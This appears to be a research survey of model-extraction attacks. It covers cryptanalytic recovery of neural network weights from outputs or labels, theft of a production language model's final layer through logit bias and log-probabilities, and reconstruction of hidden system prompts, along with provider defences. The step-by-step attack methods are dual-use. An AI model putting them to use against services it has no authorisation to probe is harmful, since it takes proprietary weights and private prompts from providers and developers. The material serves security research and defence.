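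In 1991, Eric Baum gave an algorithm that learns small neural networks from the labels of chosen inputs. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues report in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) that Baum proved it works in polynomial time for networks of up to four neurons and had preliminary evidence for up to 200. They contrast this with Blum and Rivest's 1993 result for a learner that can't choose the inputs, which shows that deciding whether any network of three neurons fits a given list of examples is NP-complete. Choosing the inputs can therefore make learning much easier.

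*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr et al., 2016) extended the problem to commercial services. Its simplest target was logistic regression. For each input x, the attacker receives a probability p and can compute log(p/(1 − p)) = w·x + b, which gives a linear equation in the unknown weights w and bias b.

Suppose a model has two inputs and the API returns probabilities of 27%, 73% and 88% for (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The corresponding log-odds are about −1, 1 and 2. From these three queries the attacker can work out that b = −1 and that the weights are 2 and 3, which is the whole model. If the API returned only labels, the attacker could still find the weights up to a common factor, as Lowd and Meek's spammer did for a linear filter.

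### One neuron

A neural network isn't linear, so three equations won't do. A typical neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant called the bias, and passes on the result if it is positive or 0 if it isn't. The last step is the function max(0, u), known as ReLU. Take a network with one input and one neuron:

f(x) = 3 max(0, 2x − 4) + 1

The output is 1 up to x = 2 and then rises with slope 6. An attacker who sees exact outputs could query x = 0, 3 and 4 and get 1, 7 and 13. The line through the last two points is 6x − 11, which equals 1 at x = 2, so the attacker knows where the kink is and the slope after it. But no query can reveal the individual factors 3 and 2, because 6 max(0, x − 2) + 1 is the same function. This is another symmetry, so a copy with either set of numbers wins the game.

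Now suppose the oracle only reports whether f exceeds 10, which happens when x is above 3.5. The attacker can use binary search to find this threshold as precisely as they like, but further queries reveal nothing else about f. The function 18 max(0, x − 3) + 1 has a different kink and slope but also crosses 10 at x = 3.5, so the oracle would give the same answers for both.

A second input changes this. Let f(x, y) = 3 max(0, 2x − 4) + y + 1, with the same oracle. The answer is "yes" when y is above 9 − 3 max(0, 2x − 4). For any fixed x, the attacker can search for the value of y at which the answer changes. This value is 9 at x = 0 and x = 2, 3 at x = 3, and −3 at x = 4. The decision boundary is flat up to x = 2, then falls with slope −6, so the kink is now visible in the labels.

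### From gradients to exact outputs

Extraction researchers commonly use five versions of the oracle, which return the top label, the top label with its probability, the top k labels with their probabilities, all the probabilities, or all the logits. Milli and colleagues (2019) assumed an oracle that reveals even more by returning the gradient of the output with respect to the input, which some services might offer as an explanation of a decision.

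For the one-neuron network, the gradient is 0 to the left of the kink and 6 to the right. In a network with 784 inputs, the gradient has 784 entries, so its change across a neuron's kink reveals all of that neuron's input weights at once, multiplied by a common factor. Milli and colleagues proved that this is enough to extract a network with one hidden layer, meaning one layer of neurons between input and output. Jagielski and colleagues (2020) then did it in practice with ordinary outputs, estimating the gradient from the differences between outputs at nearby inputs.

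The 2020 attack by Carlini and colleagues extended this to deeper networks. It looks for kinks with the second difference

(f(x + h) + f(x − h) − 2f(x)) / h

which is zero wherever the function is straight. In the one-neuron example with h = 0.1, it is (7.6 + 6.4 − 14)/0.1 = 0 at x = 3 and (1.6 + 1 − 2)/0.1 = 6 at x = 2.

With several inputs, the attacker measures the change in slope at a kink in many directions. For the neuron 3 max(0, 2x − 5y), the change is 3 × 2 = 6 for a step along x and 3 × 5 = 15 for a step along y. For a step along both, it is 3 × |2 − 5| = 9. It would have been 21 if the weights had the same sign, so the weights are in the ratio 2 to −5. This ratio is called the neuron's signature. After finding every signature in the first layer and the overall sign of each neuron's weights, the attacker can calculate what that layer does to any input and attack the second layer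 as if it were the first.

| Layers (inputs first, output last) | Parameters | Queries | Largest error in any output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | 3.0 million | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 784-32-1 | 25,120 | 602,000 | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 80-40-20-1 | 4,020 | 371,000 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 40-20-10-10-1 | 1,110 | 228,000 | 9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10-20-20-1 | 420 | 140,000 | 2 × 10⁻¹² |

The largest network classified handwritten digits, and the attack on it took less than an hour and about 30 queries per parameter. Jagielski and colleagues' attack had used 1.2 million queries on a network of the same size, but the output of its copy could differ from the original's by more than 30. Rolnick and Körding's attack, with a budget of 33 million queries, failed ten times on the network with 420 parameters.

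Recovering the signs was much harder than recovering the signatures. The second difference is the same for max(0, u) and max(0, −u), so a kink doesn't show on which side the neuron is active. With a single neuron, the active side is obvious because the other side is flat. But max(0, u) = max(0, −u) + u, and in a larger network the extra u could come from other neurons. For most networks, the 2020 method had to try every combination of signs in a layer, which is about a million for 20 neurons and 10⁷⁷ for 256.

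In 2024, Canales-Martínez and colleagues used a statistical test to recover each neuron's sign in polynomial time. At a kink, they nudge the input in a direction that moves the target neuron by ε and each of the other d neurons in its layer by about ε/√d, so the other neurons' combined change has length ε. On the side of the kink where the target neuron is active, it adds its own ε at a right angle, for a total of about 1.4ε, so the network's output tends to change faster there. They repeat the test at many kinks and take a vote to decide the sign. The network they attacked had eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.25 million parameters, but they relied on the 2020 method for the signatures.

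Full attacks have progressed more slowly. Foerster and colleagues combined the two methods, but only on networks with up to 100 neurons in two hidden layers. According to *Normal Alignment* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an attack presented at the Eurocrypt 2026 conference extended practical extraction from three hidden layers to eight.

### Labels alone

All of these attacks need the logits to about 16 digits, which few services return. In 2024, Yi Chen and colleagues published the first attack of this kind that uses only labels. It needs a polynomial number of queries but exponential time, and they demonstrated it on two-class networks with at most four neurons.

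Carlini and colleagues found a much faster method the same year. It uses the bends in the decision boundary, as in the example with two inputs:

1. Take two random inputs with different labels and search the line between them for a point on the boundary.
2. Find another boundary point nearby and keep walking in that direction. The walk stays on the boundary as long as the boundary is flat.
3. When the labels show that the walk has left the boundary, go back to where the boundary bent. Some neuron switches on or off at this point, which is called a dual point.
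4. Measure the tilt of the boundary on both sides of the bend. To do this, take a small step along one input, search along another for the way back to the boundary, and repeat for all the inputs.

In three dimensions, the two flat pieces of boundary meet in a line, which lies in the plane where the neuron switches. Many planes contain that line, but a second line from another bend of the same neuron determines the right one. Two unrelated lines almost never lie in a common plane, so the attacker can also check whether two bends belong to the same neuron by testing whether their lines share a plane.

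In step 4, measuring both tilts for a single bend takes about 250,000 queries with 3,072 inputs and, say, 40 queries per search. The early layers need a few thousand bends, but the later ones can need millions because some neurons hardly ever switch.

To find a neuron's sign, the attacker moves away from the bend on each side and measures the distance to the next bend caused by a later layer. Later neurons tend to change about 1.2 times as fast on the active side, so the next bend usually comes sooner there. For some neurons, a single test is barely more accurate than chance. If it is right 55% of the time, the attacker needs about 1,000 tests to be 99% confident.

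The target was a network with 935,370 parameters and 832 neurons in four hidden layers, trained on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy was only 52%, which is normal for this simple design. Recovering the signatures took about 16 hours on a 256-core machine, and recovering the signs took another 8.5 hours.

The paper acknowledges that these times leave out a lot. The program calculated the boundary's tilt from the network's own parameters instead of measuring it with queries. It also assumed that all earlier layers were known perfectly, and it skipped matching bends to neurons, which would have taken weeks. The experiment shows that each part of the method works, but nobody had yet stolen a network this way using only an oracle. A later version of the paper includes a full attack using labels alone, but on an artificial network whose weights didn't come from training.

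### Is it polynomial?

The title of the 2024 paper describes the method as "Polynomial Time", meaning that the work grows no faster than some power of the network's size. Ito, Miura and Todo disputed this in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025). They argue that some neurons in deep networks almost never switch, which matters because the method can only find neurons that do.

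Suppose the attacker of the one-neuron network could only try values of x above 2. The output would always be 6x − 11, so the attacker would see only a straight line. The attacker can switch this neuron off by trying x = 0. But a neuron in a later layer receives the outputs of earlier neurons, which are never negative. If it computes 2h₁ + h₂ + 1 from two such outputs, the result is always at least 1, so no input can switch the neuron off.

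Ito and colleagues call a neuron persistent if it is always or almost always active, and dead if it is always or almost always inactive. Dead neurons don't hinder the attacker, because a copy can leave them out. A persistent neuron affects all or almost all outputs, but the attacker finds no bend in the network's output from which to recover the neuron's weights.

To find out how common such neurons are, they trained networks with 20 layers and 256 neurons per hidden layer on two standard collections of small images. They then used random inputs to find the neuron in each layer that was least often active and the one that was least often inactive. Both frequencies fell exponentially with depth. The number of bends the attack found for a neuron was roughly proportional to 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of inputs that activate it. This is the probability that the neuron is active for one of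 two random inputs and inactive for the other. If a neuron is inactive once in a billion inputs, only about one pair in 500 million will fall on opposite sides of its bend.

Missing a single persistent neuron also causes errors in recovering the next layer. In a test of recovering the tenth layer with one persistent neuron in the ninth left out, the error in the recovered weights shrank at first as more bends were used, then levelled off. Wider networks had smaller errors, but an attacker can't make the victim's network wider.

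They recover persistent neurons from the layer after them. A neuron that is always active is a linear function, so its weights pass unchanged into the next layer. For example, if 2x − 4 is always positive and a neuron in the next layer multiplies it by 3, the second neuron's bends contain 6x − 12. If there are several persistent neurons, the attacker sees only mixtures of their weights, and needs at least as many different mixtures as there are persistent neurons. The copy then computes these mixtures without applying ReLU. In experiments on networks with 1, 2 and 13 persistent neurons in the fourth layer, this recovered the right mixtures almost exactly.

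Whether extraction is polynomial therefore depends partly on what counts as a win for the adversary. If g has to equal f on every input, the attacker has to find even a neuron that switches once in a trillion inputs, which would take about a trillion attempts by random search. If g may be wrong on a tiny fraction δ of inputs, the attacker can treat that neuron as always active. With 20 persistent or dead neurons that each switch at most once in a billion inputs, the copy is wrong on at most 2 inputs in 100 million.

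Ito and colleagues make a strong case against the original claim. The 2024 attack had succeeded on a network with four hidden layers, but one such network is little evidence of how the work grows with depth. However, they got their exponential by measuring how rarely random inputs switch certain neurons in certain trained networks. This doesn't prove that every attack using labels must be slow, since a better attacker might search for inputs that switch a particular neuron. They also call both their own attack and the original "entirely theoretical", because both assume that the attacker can locate bends without numerical error.

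### Attacks that use the oracle for every step

Several papers from August and September 2026 addressed the steps that earlier experiments had skipped. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, sped up the matching of bends to neurons. The older method compares every pair of bends with a slow calculation. Theirs estimates the direction of the neuron's weights from each bend separately, and two bends probably belong to the same neuron if their estimates are nearly parallel. Matching 2,000 bends took about a minute instead of an estimated 847 hours. For 100,000 bends in the first layer of the CIFAR-10 network, they estimated that the old method would take 94 years on their computer, so the estimate of "weeks" may have been too low.

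Errors in recovering the signs could also keep the attack from running in polynomial time. Tang and colleagues tried the 2024 sign test on a network with eight hidden layers, where a single vote was right only 52% to 57% of the time. The test also gave some wrong signs high confidence. Even after combining it with a second method, an attacker would have had to try up to 2⁵² combinations to correct the mistakes, and up to 2⁸² for another network.

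Their replacement uses directions the attacker has already measured to find the signatures, and it doesn't walk anywhere. In the example with two inputs, the direction perpendicular to the boundary is (0, 1) on the inactive side and (6, 1) on the active side. The neuron's weight for x appears only on the active side, so the perpendicular there points more towards the neuron's own weights. In a larger network this is true only on average, but in the deep layers about 70% of the votes were right, compared with about 53% for the old test.

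Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, independently used the same difference. With 50 bends per neuron, they found 506 of 510 signs in layers two to five of a network trained on handwritten digits. They then combined all the steps into the first full attack on trained deep networks that uses only labels.

| Experiment | Target | Recovered | Time and queries | Taken from inside the model |
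|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues (2024) | 4 hidden layers, 832 neurons | Signatures and signs, tested separately | 24.5 hours | Boundary tilts, earlier layers, matching |
| Chen and colleagues | 4 hidden layers of 64 | Signatures of layers 1 and 2, and 26 in layer 3 | Layer 2: 4.2 hours, 1.8 billion queries | Nothing |
| Chen and colleagues | LeNet-5, a small convolutional network | Both convolutional layers | 12.7 hours, 2.1 billion queries | Nothing |
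| Tang and colleagues | 8 hidden layers of 64 | All 512 signs | 28 minutes, an estimated 2.4 billion queries | Boundary tilts, earlier layers, signatures |
| Tang and colleagues | 4 hidden layers, 320 neurons | All 320 signs | 39 minutes, 440 million queries | Earlier layers, signatures |
| Ito and colleagues (2026) | 4 or 6 hidden layers of 16 | All but dead and almost dead neurons | Not comparable | Nothing |

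The only complete attack in the table is on the smallest networks. The copies gave the same label as the original on more than 98% of 100,000 random inputs. These inputs were noise rather than digits, so the figure doesn't measure how often the two would agree on real handwriting. The copies are also far less precise than those made from exact outputs, which are correct to seven or more decimal places.

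Convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, are easier targets in one respect. A convolutional layer applies the same small grid of weights, its kernel, all over the image, so bends from thousands of neurons carry information about the same few weights. The two layers of LeNet-5 that Chen and colleagues recovered have more than 6,000 neurons but only 2,550 weights, ignoring biases.

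The answer to the objection about persistent neurons works in experiments. On the networks tested, the sign and matching problems no longer require exponential guessing or decades of computing. Nobody has yet shown that the combined attack stays polynomial as networks get deeper.

### What the attacker still has to be given

The 2020 attack and the early attacks on labels assumed that the adversary knows the architecture. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* that an attacker with exact outputs does not need to know it. The attacker guesses that a layer has one neuron, then two, and so on. If the guess is too high, the weights recovered for the next layer end in zeros, one for each extra neuron. Carlini and colleagues have described a way to find layer widths from labels by counting groups of matching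 bends, but Shen and colleagues knew of no full attack that had done this on a deep network.

In *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) recovered the architecture of convolutional layers from either exact outputs or labels. A neuron in such a layer takes input from only a small patch of the image, so its weights on the rest of the image are zero. If the nonzero weights form a 5 by 5 square, the kernel is 5 by 5. They identified the architecture of every network they tested, with few extra queries.

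Precision is harder to do without. Most of these attacks assume that the network calculates with 64-bit numbers, which are accurate to about 16 digits. Many real networks use 16-bit numbers, which are about 0.001 apart just above 1. In the one-neuron example, f(2.00001) is 1.00006, which a 16-bit network would round to 1, so the attacker would miss the kink. The attacker could take bigger steps, but in a large network these are more likely to cross another neuron's kink.

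*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) says that the existing attacks don't apply to its own targets, which are larger convolutional networks with 16-bit arithmetic. Abad, Carlet and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful in *Beyond Scalar Probes*. They improve the estimates by using all of a network's outputs instead of just one, which only helps an attacker who sees those outputs. They tested their method at 64, 32 and 16 bits.

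The attacks also assume that the oracle accepts any list of real numbers. The commercial image detector in Debenedetti and colleagues' test accepted only whole brightness steps. On such a service, a binary search for the boundary stops after about eight queries per pixel value, much too early to measure the boundary's tilt accurately. The extraction game doesn't have this limit unless its definition restricts the oracle's inputs.

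Even without these obstacles, the number of queries is a serious problem. Recovering the second layer of Chen and colleagues' digit classifier takes 1.8 billion queries, which would cost $180,000 at the price Choquette-Choo and colleagues paid for label queries, while almost anyone can train a better digit classifier for free.

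## Log-probabilities and logit bias in commercial language model APIs

The attacks on small networks don't work on large language models. These models take tokens as input, so an attacker can't change an input slightly to look for a kink, and they contain types of layer that those attacks can't handle. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues started from the output end of the network instead and recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models for less than $20. Their attack relied on the API's logit bias, which let customers adjust the model's scores for tokens, and on the log-probabilities it returned, which showed some of the results.

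### The API as an oracle

A language model turns a prompt p into a list of h numbers, its hidden state g(p). The last layer then computes one logit for each token in the vocabulary:

z = W · g(p)

W is a table of weights with one row per token and h columns. The vocabulary is usually much larger than h. The LLaMA models, for example, have 32,000 tokens and hidden dimensions between 4,096 and 8,192.

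The log-probability of token i is y_i = z_i − N, where z_i is the token's logit and N is the logarithm of the sum of e^z over all tokens. Subtracting N makes the probabilities add up to 1.

A logit bias is a number that the customer adds to a token's logit before the model chooses the next token. A developer can ban a word with a bias of −100, or make it slightly more common with a bias of 1. When Carlini and colleagues began their work, OpenAI accepted biases from −100 to 100 on up to 300 tokens per request, and returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens. They wrote this as a single oracle:

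O(p, b) = the K largest log-probabilities for the logits W · g(p) + b

The adversary chooses the prompt p and the list of biases b, and tries to recover h or W. Carlini and colleagues assume that the oracle leaks nothing else, for example through its response time.

### Counting the dimensions

A model with four tokens and a hidden state of two numbers, u and v, might have the logits u, v, u + v and 2u − v. If two prompts give the outputs (3, 1, 4, 5) and (1, 2, 3, 0), every later output is a weighted sum of these two. If the next output begins with 2 and 3, it has to be 0.2 times the first plus 1.4 times the second, so the attacker can calculate that the other two logits are 5 and 1.

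Similarly, a real model's outputs may have 100,000 entries but lie in a space of at most h dimensions. An attacker can find h by collecting outputs for many random prompts and counting how many are linearly independent. Rounding errors make every output look slightly independent, so in practice the attacker calculates singular values, which measure how far the collection extends in each of a set of perpendicular directions. Only h of these values could be above zero without rounding, and they still drop sharply after the first h when the outputs are rounded. The attacker needs the logits of only slightly more than h tokens, rather than the whole vocabulary.

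On five of six open models, this method gave the true dimension or missed it by one. On the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of 768, because the other 11 directions contribute so little that they disappear at the model's normal precision.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently discovered the same weakness in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They collected nearly 6,000 outputs from OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo for under $1,000 and found that the singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They guessed that the true dimension was 4,096, because corrupted outputs would inflate the count and developers usually choose powers of two.

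The second reason is weak, because Carlini and colleagues found that another OpenAI model, babbage-002, has 1,536 dimensions, which isn't a power of two. They also measured gpt-3.5-turbo, and OpenAI confirmed their figure but asked them not to publish it. Finlayson and colleagues also estimated that gpt-3.5-turbo uses about 7 billion parameters at a time, but this depends on their guess of 4,096 dimensions.

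### Why the layer comes back only up to a matrix

The last layer has a symmetry like the one in the one-neuron network. If the hidden state is a single number, 4, and the last layer multiplies it by 1, 2 and 3, the logits are 4, 8 and 12. A hidden state of 2 and a last layer that multiplies it by 2, 4 and 6 would give the same logits.

With h dimensions, the unknown factor becomes an invertible matrix G with h rows and columns, since

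W · g(p) = (W · G) · (G⁻¹ · g(p))

The attacker recovers W · G, where W is the layer's weight matrix and G is an unknown square matrix. With 4,096 hidden dimensions and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, W has about 410 million entries and G about 17 million, so the attacker still learns most of what the layer contains.

A transformer, the design that nearly all language models use, rescales its hidden state to a fixed length. Only rotations and reflections preserve length, so G must be one of these, which leaves about half as many unknown numbers. Carlini and colleagues have a method for narrowing G down this far, but its running time can grow with the sixth power of h, and they ran it only on a model with 14 million parameters. They also proved that an attacker can't narrow G down further from the outputs alone. However, companies often store weights as 4-bit or 8-bit numbers, and in principle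 only one G would turn every recovered weight into an allowed value, though finding it may be very hard.

### Reading a hidden logit

An API that returns five log-probabilities hides the other 99,995. The attacker gets around this by using the bias to lift a token into the top five. Let R be the most likely token and i the token the attacker wants to measure. With a bias of B on token i only, the API returns

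y_R = z_R − N

y_i = z_i + B − N

The bias changes N, but N is the same in both lines, so it disappears when the attacker subtracts one from the other:

z_R − z_i = y_R − y_i + B

For example, let z_R = 5, z_i = 1 and B = 10. The biased logit of token i is 11, so the attacker sees a difference of 5 − 11 = −6. Adding 10 gives 4, the true difference. (Carlini and colleagues print the formula with −B, which would give −16. The equivalent formula in Finlayson and colleagues has the right sign.)

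The attacker learns only the differences between logits, which is enough because adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the model's behaviour. Each reply can include R and four other tokens, so recovering one full output takes 25,000 queries for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

Carlini and colleagues reduced the cost by getting several outputs from one request. They gave one token a bias so large that the model repeated it, and gave four others a slightly smaller bias. Each repetition lengthens the text, so each position shows the four tokens' scores for a different prompt.

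Once the attacker has collected enough full outputs to span the whole space, each new one also takes far fewer calls, because a few logits determine the rest, as in the example with four tokens. For a model with 100,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions, Finlayson and colleagues estimate that this reduces the number of calls per new output from 20,000 to about 800.

Finlayson and colleagues found that, unlike the formal oracle, OpenAI's API could return slightly different log-probabilities for identical requests, perhaps because the requests ran on different hardware. To tell these versions of the output apart, they left two tokens unbiased in every request. The difference between those tokens' log-probabilities doesn't depend on the bias applied to other tokens, so they could use it to identify which version a reply came from. They estimated that having four versions would raise the number of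 API calls per output from 25,000 to 133,000.

### With one score or none

A provider might try to stop the attack by returning only the top token's log-probability and allowing no bias except −1. The target token then never appears in the reply. But lowering its logit makes every other token slightly more likely, and the size of that change depends on how likely the target was. If the top token's probability rises from P to P′, the target's probability is

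(1 − P/P′) / (1 − 1/e)

Suppose the top token's probability rises from 50% to 53.4%. Then P/P′ is about 0.937, and the formula gives 0.063/0.632, or about 10%. Carlini and colleagues call this result a log-probability in their main text, but their derivation shows that it is the probability itself. The method is imprecise for rare tokens. A token with a probability of one in a million would raise the top token's probability only from 50% to about 50.00003%, a difference that rounding can easily erase.

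If the API returns no scores, the attacker can still raise the target token's bias until the model chooses that token. In the earlier example, this happens when the bias passes 4. Ten steps of binary search between 0 and 100 find this threshold to within 0.1, provided the service always chooses the most likely token. It does so when the customer sets the temperature, which controls the amount of randomness in the choice, to zero.

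A better version biases many tokens at once. The attacker then learns that the output token's biased logit is at least as high as every other token's.

| Attack | Scores returned | Bits of precision | Queries per logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four tokens and a reference | Top five | 23.0 | 0.25 |
| Five tokens, no reference | Top five | 11.5 | 0.64 |
| Bias of −1 | Top one | 6.1 | 1.0 |
| Binary search, one token at a time | None | 7.2 | 10.0 |
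| Many tokens at once | None | 15.7 | 5.4 |
| Many tokens, better-chosen biases | None | 18.0 | 3.7 |

The best attack without scores was much more precise than the attack with one score, but it needed nearly four times as many queries. The attack in the second row measures five tokens per reply, while the one in the first row measures four, so it should need fewer queries. However, its equations magnify rounding errors, so the attacker has to repeat queries.

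The number of queries used by the attack in the last row can't be reduced much. Each reply is one of about 300 biased tokens, so it carries at most 8.2 bits of information. If the logits are evenly spread over a range of 100, measuring them to 18 bits takes at least 3 queries per logit on average, and the attack uses 3.7.

### What it cost on OpenAI's models

OpenAI gave Carlini and colleagues permission to attack five of its models and confirmed that all five measured dimensions were correct.

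| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

They extracted the last layer of only two models, ada and babbage. With the G that best aligned the stolen weights with the real ones, the typical error was 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage. In their tests on open models, random weights had an error of about 0.02.

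Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer and no obvious way to extend the attack to the layer before it. But the result mattered because nobody had previously extracted such precise information from a deployed transformer. The attack also let them work out how ada and babbage rescale their hidden states, which OpenAI hadn't published. Subtracting the average output from all the others removes one dimension under one common rescaling method and none under another. It removed one for both models, which indicates that they use the first method.

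Finlayson and colleagues thought the leak did more good than harm. Two models almost never share the same output space, so the space can be used to identify a model. In tests on checkpoints of one small open model, an output fit the space of the checkpoint that produced it but not the spaces of the checkpoints saved just before and after.

A customer could use this to check what a provider is serving. If the outputs change but the space they span stays the same, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the space changes too, the provider has updated the last layer. The same test could expose a company that secretly resells an open model in breach of its licence, although the company could evade it with a little fine-tuning.

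### Recovering hidden prompts

Many applications put instructions that the user can't see, called a system prompt, before the user's message. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, tried to reconstruct hidden prompts from log-probabilities:

1. The target model answers a hidden prompt. At every token of the answer, the attacker obtains the log-probabilities of slightly more than h tokens.
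2. These determine the model's hidden state at that point, up to an unknown matrix.
3. A second model, the inverter, takes the sequence of hidden states and writes its guess at the prompt. The attacker trains it beforehand on the target's answers to 2 million known prompts.

An earlier method needed the whole vocabulary at a single position, which for GPT-3.5 Turbo means 100,277 log-probabilities. The new one needs about 4,600 per position, so for the same price it can follow the answer for 21 tokens. These are the shares of prompts that each method recovered word for word from Llama 2 Chat:

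| Method | Ordinary instructions | Coding prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the answers only | 21% | 17% |
| Best earlier method with log-probabilities | 23% | 8% |
| New method, 1 token of the answer | 24% | 3% |
| New method, 64 tokens of the answer | 51% | 60% |

Complete scores at one position were therefore no more useful than ordinary text. The improvement came from using scores from successive positions in the answer, because models tend to repeat or paraphrase parts of their prompt as they answer.

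System prompts were much harder to recover. Even after extra training on 50 examples from each of two collections, the inverter's guesses scored only 51 and 44 out of 100 for overlap with the real text. The inverter also transferred badly to Mistral 7B, a model it hadn't trained on, where it scored 38 on ordinary instructions, while a method that reads only text scored 61.

Nazir and colleagues used open models, where they could read the log-probabilities directly. Against an API, recovering 4,600 logits for each of 64 answer tokens would take about 74,000 queries at the best rate in Carlini and colleagues' table, and more than a million if the API returned no log-probabilities. The attacker would also need an unusual set of permissions, because someone using an application normally sees only text, and the API customer who can set a bias is usually the developer who wrote the system prompt.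 The attack applies best where an application passes these parameters on to its users, or where the provider adds its own hidden instructions.

### Forbidding two parameters together

Carlini and colleagues suggested that providers refuse any request that both sets a logit bias and asks for log-probabilities. Customers could still use either one alone. OpenAI's response was similar: it stopped the bias from affecting the log-probabilities it returned. In formal terms, it replaced one oracle with two:

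| | Input | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Prompt and biases | Top log-probabilities, with the biases applied |
| After, first oracle | Prompt | Top log-probabilities, without biases |
| After, second oracle | Prompt and biases | The chosen token |

The attacker can still use both oracles as often as its budget allows, but no single answer combines the two. In the earlier example, the first oracle reports y_R but never y_i, because token i isn't in the top five. The second shows that token i loses with a bias of 3.9 and wins with 4.1. The attacker can still find the difference of 4, but has to search for it instead of subtracting. At the best rates in the table of attacks, searching takes about 15 times as many queries. Carlini and colleagues estimate that it costs about ten times as much.

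The usual labels can't describe this change, because the model was black-box both before and after it. Some researchers call access to token probabilities grey-box, but that label would also stay the same, since customers could see probabilities in both cases. Even the more detailed scheme of Zhou and colleagues has a single class, the "query-only user", for customers who see text with or without log-probabilities. Any scale that gives each permission a fixed weight would miss that logit bias and log-probabilities are much more useful to an attacker in the same answer than in separate ones.

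OpenAI had already made a similar change in 2023, when it stopped customers from combining log-probabilities with the echo parameter, which repeats the prompt in the reply. The combination had given customers the log-probability of every token in a text they supplied, which most membership inference attacks on language models require.

Other defences restrict developers more or protect less. Removing logit bias would stop all the attacks that Finlayson and colleagues knew of, but developers use it to control what a model writes. Carlini and colleagues warn that other settings, such as temperature, might also leak logits. They propose replacing logit bias with a list of forbidden tokens, which should stop their attack. The list would still need a length limit if the API reported log-probabilities after applying it, because a customer could work through the vocabulary by repeatedly forbidding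 the most likely tokens to see the next ones.

A provider could also hide the model's width by adding fake dimensions. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small appear to have 1,024 dimensions by adding columns to the last layer and feeding them small random numbers, with almost no loss of quality. Storing the weights less precisely doesn't help, since the attack worked equally well on a LLaMA model at 16, 8 and 4 bits.

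### What current APIs return

OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the current reference page for its chat API, still documents both parameters. A customer can set biases from −100 to 100 and request log-probabilities for up to 20 tokens at each position, four times as many as in the 2024 attack. The page's example requests use GPT-6.2 Astra, but it doesn't list which models accept each parameter. According to the page, support can differ by model, particularly for newer reasoning models, which work through a problem in hidden text before they answer.

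Microsoft also serves OpenAI's models, and its documentation lists log-probabilities, logit bias and temperature as unsupported with reasoning models. According to a reply in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, reasoning models have lacked log-probabilities since the first one, o1-preview, in 2024.

Developers' own tests gave less consistent results. In the forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, one user found that gpt-5-chat-latest accepted a logit bias but rejected requests for log-probabilities. Another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, reports that GPT-5.1 returned log-probabilities for five tokens, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the chosen token's log-probability but gave a server error when asked for two or more alternatives. A later test got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4 and an error from GPT-5.4 mini. The developers couldn't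 tell whether the errors came from a deliberate restriction or a bug.

Google has both expanded and restricted access to log-probabilities. In July 2025, Dong (2025) announced in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* that they were available for Gemini models on Google's Vertex AI service. The post told developers that the model's reasoning was "no longer a black box", though researchers would still have called their access black-box. Users in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* later reported that the feature had worked on previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro before the service began rejecting their requests. J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, got log-probabilities from Gemini 2.5 Flash but not from 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash.

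| Model | Log-probabilities | Logit bias |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI reasoning models, according to Microsoft | No | No |
| gpt-5-chat-latest | No | Yes |
| GPT-5.1 | Yes, at least five | Not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | Chosen token only; later 20 | Not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes, with one report of failure | Not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | In preview, then withdrawn | Not tested |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | No | Not tested |

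Most of these entries are based on one or two developers' tests and could change without notice. They also don't show that the companies acted for security reasons. Hidden reasoning would probably obstruct the attack anyway, because the attacker has to measure the same logits over many queries, and a model that reasons differently each time reaches a different hidden state before its first visible token.

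Withdrawing log-probabilities also has drawbacks. Developers use them to judge how confident a model is, and companies can use them to look for stolen copies of their own models. In *Echoes within the Reasoning*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) hide a signature in a model's weights that the owner can later detect in the top log-probabilities of a suspicious service. They acknowledge that the check becomes infeasible if the service returns only text. The thief decides what the service returns, and returning only text attracts less suspicion if honest companies do the same.

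### Imitation from text alone

Extracting a layer requires high fidelity. An attacker who only wants a model that does the same job can use distillation, which trains a new model (the student) on the answers of an existing one (the teacher). The attacker sends the teacher a large and varied set of prompts, saves the replies, and trains the student to assign a high probability to each token in them. This requires neither logit bias nor log-probabilities, although full probability distributions would give the student more information per query because they include the teacher's probability for every alternative token.

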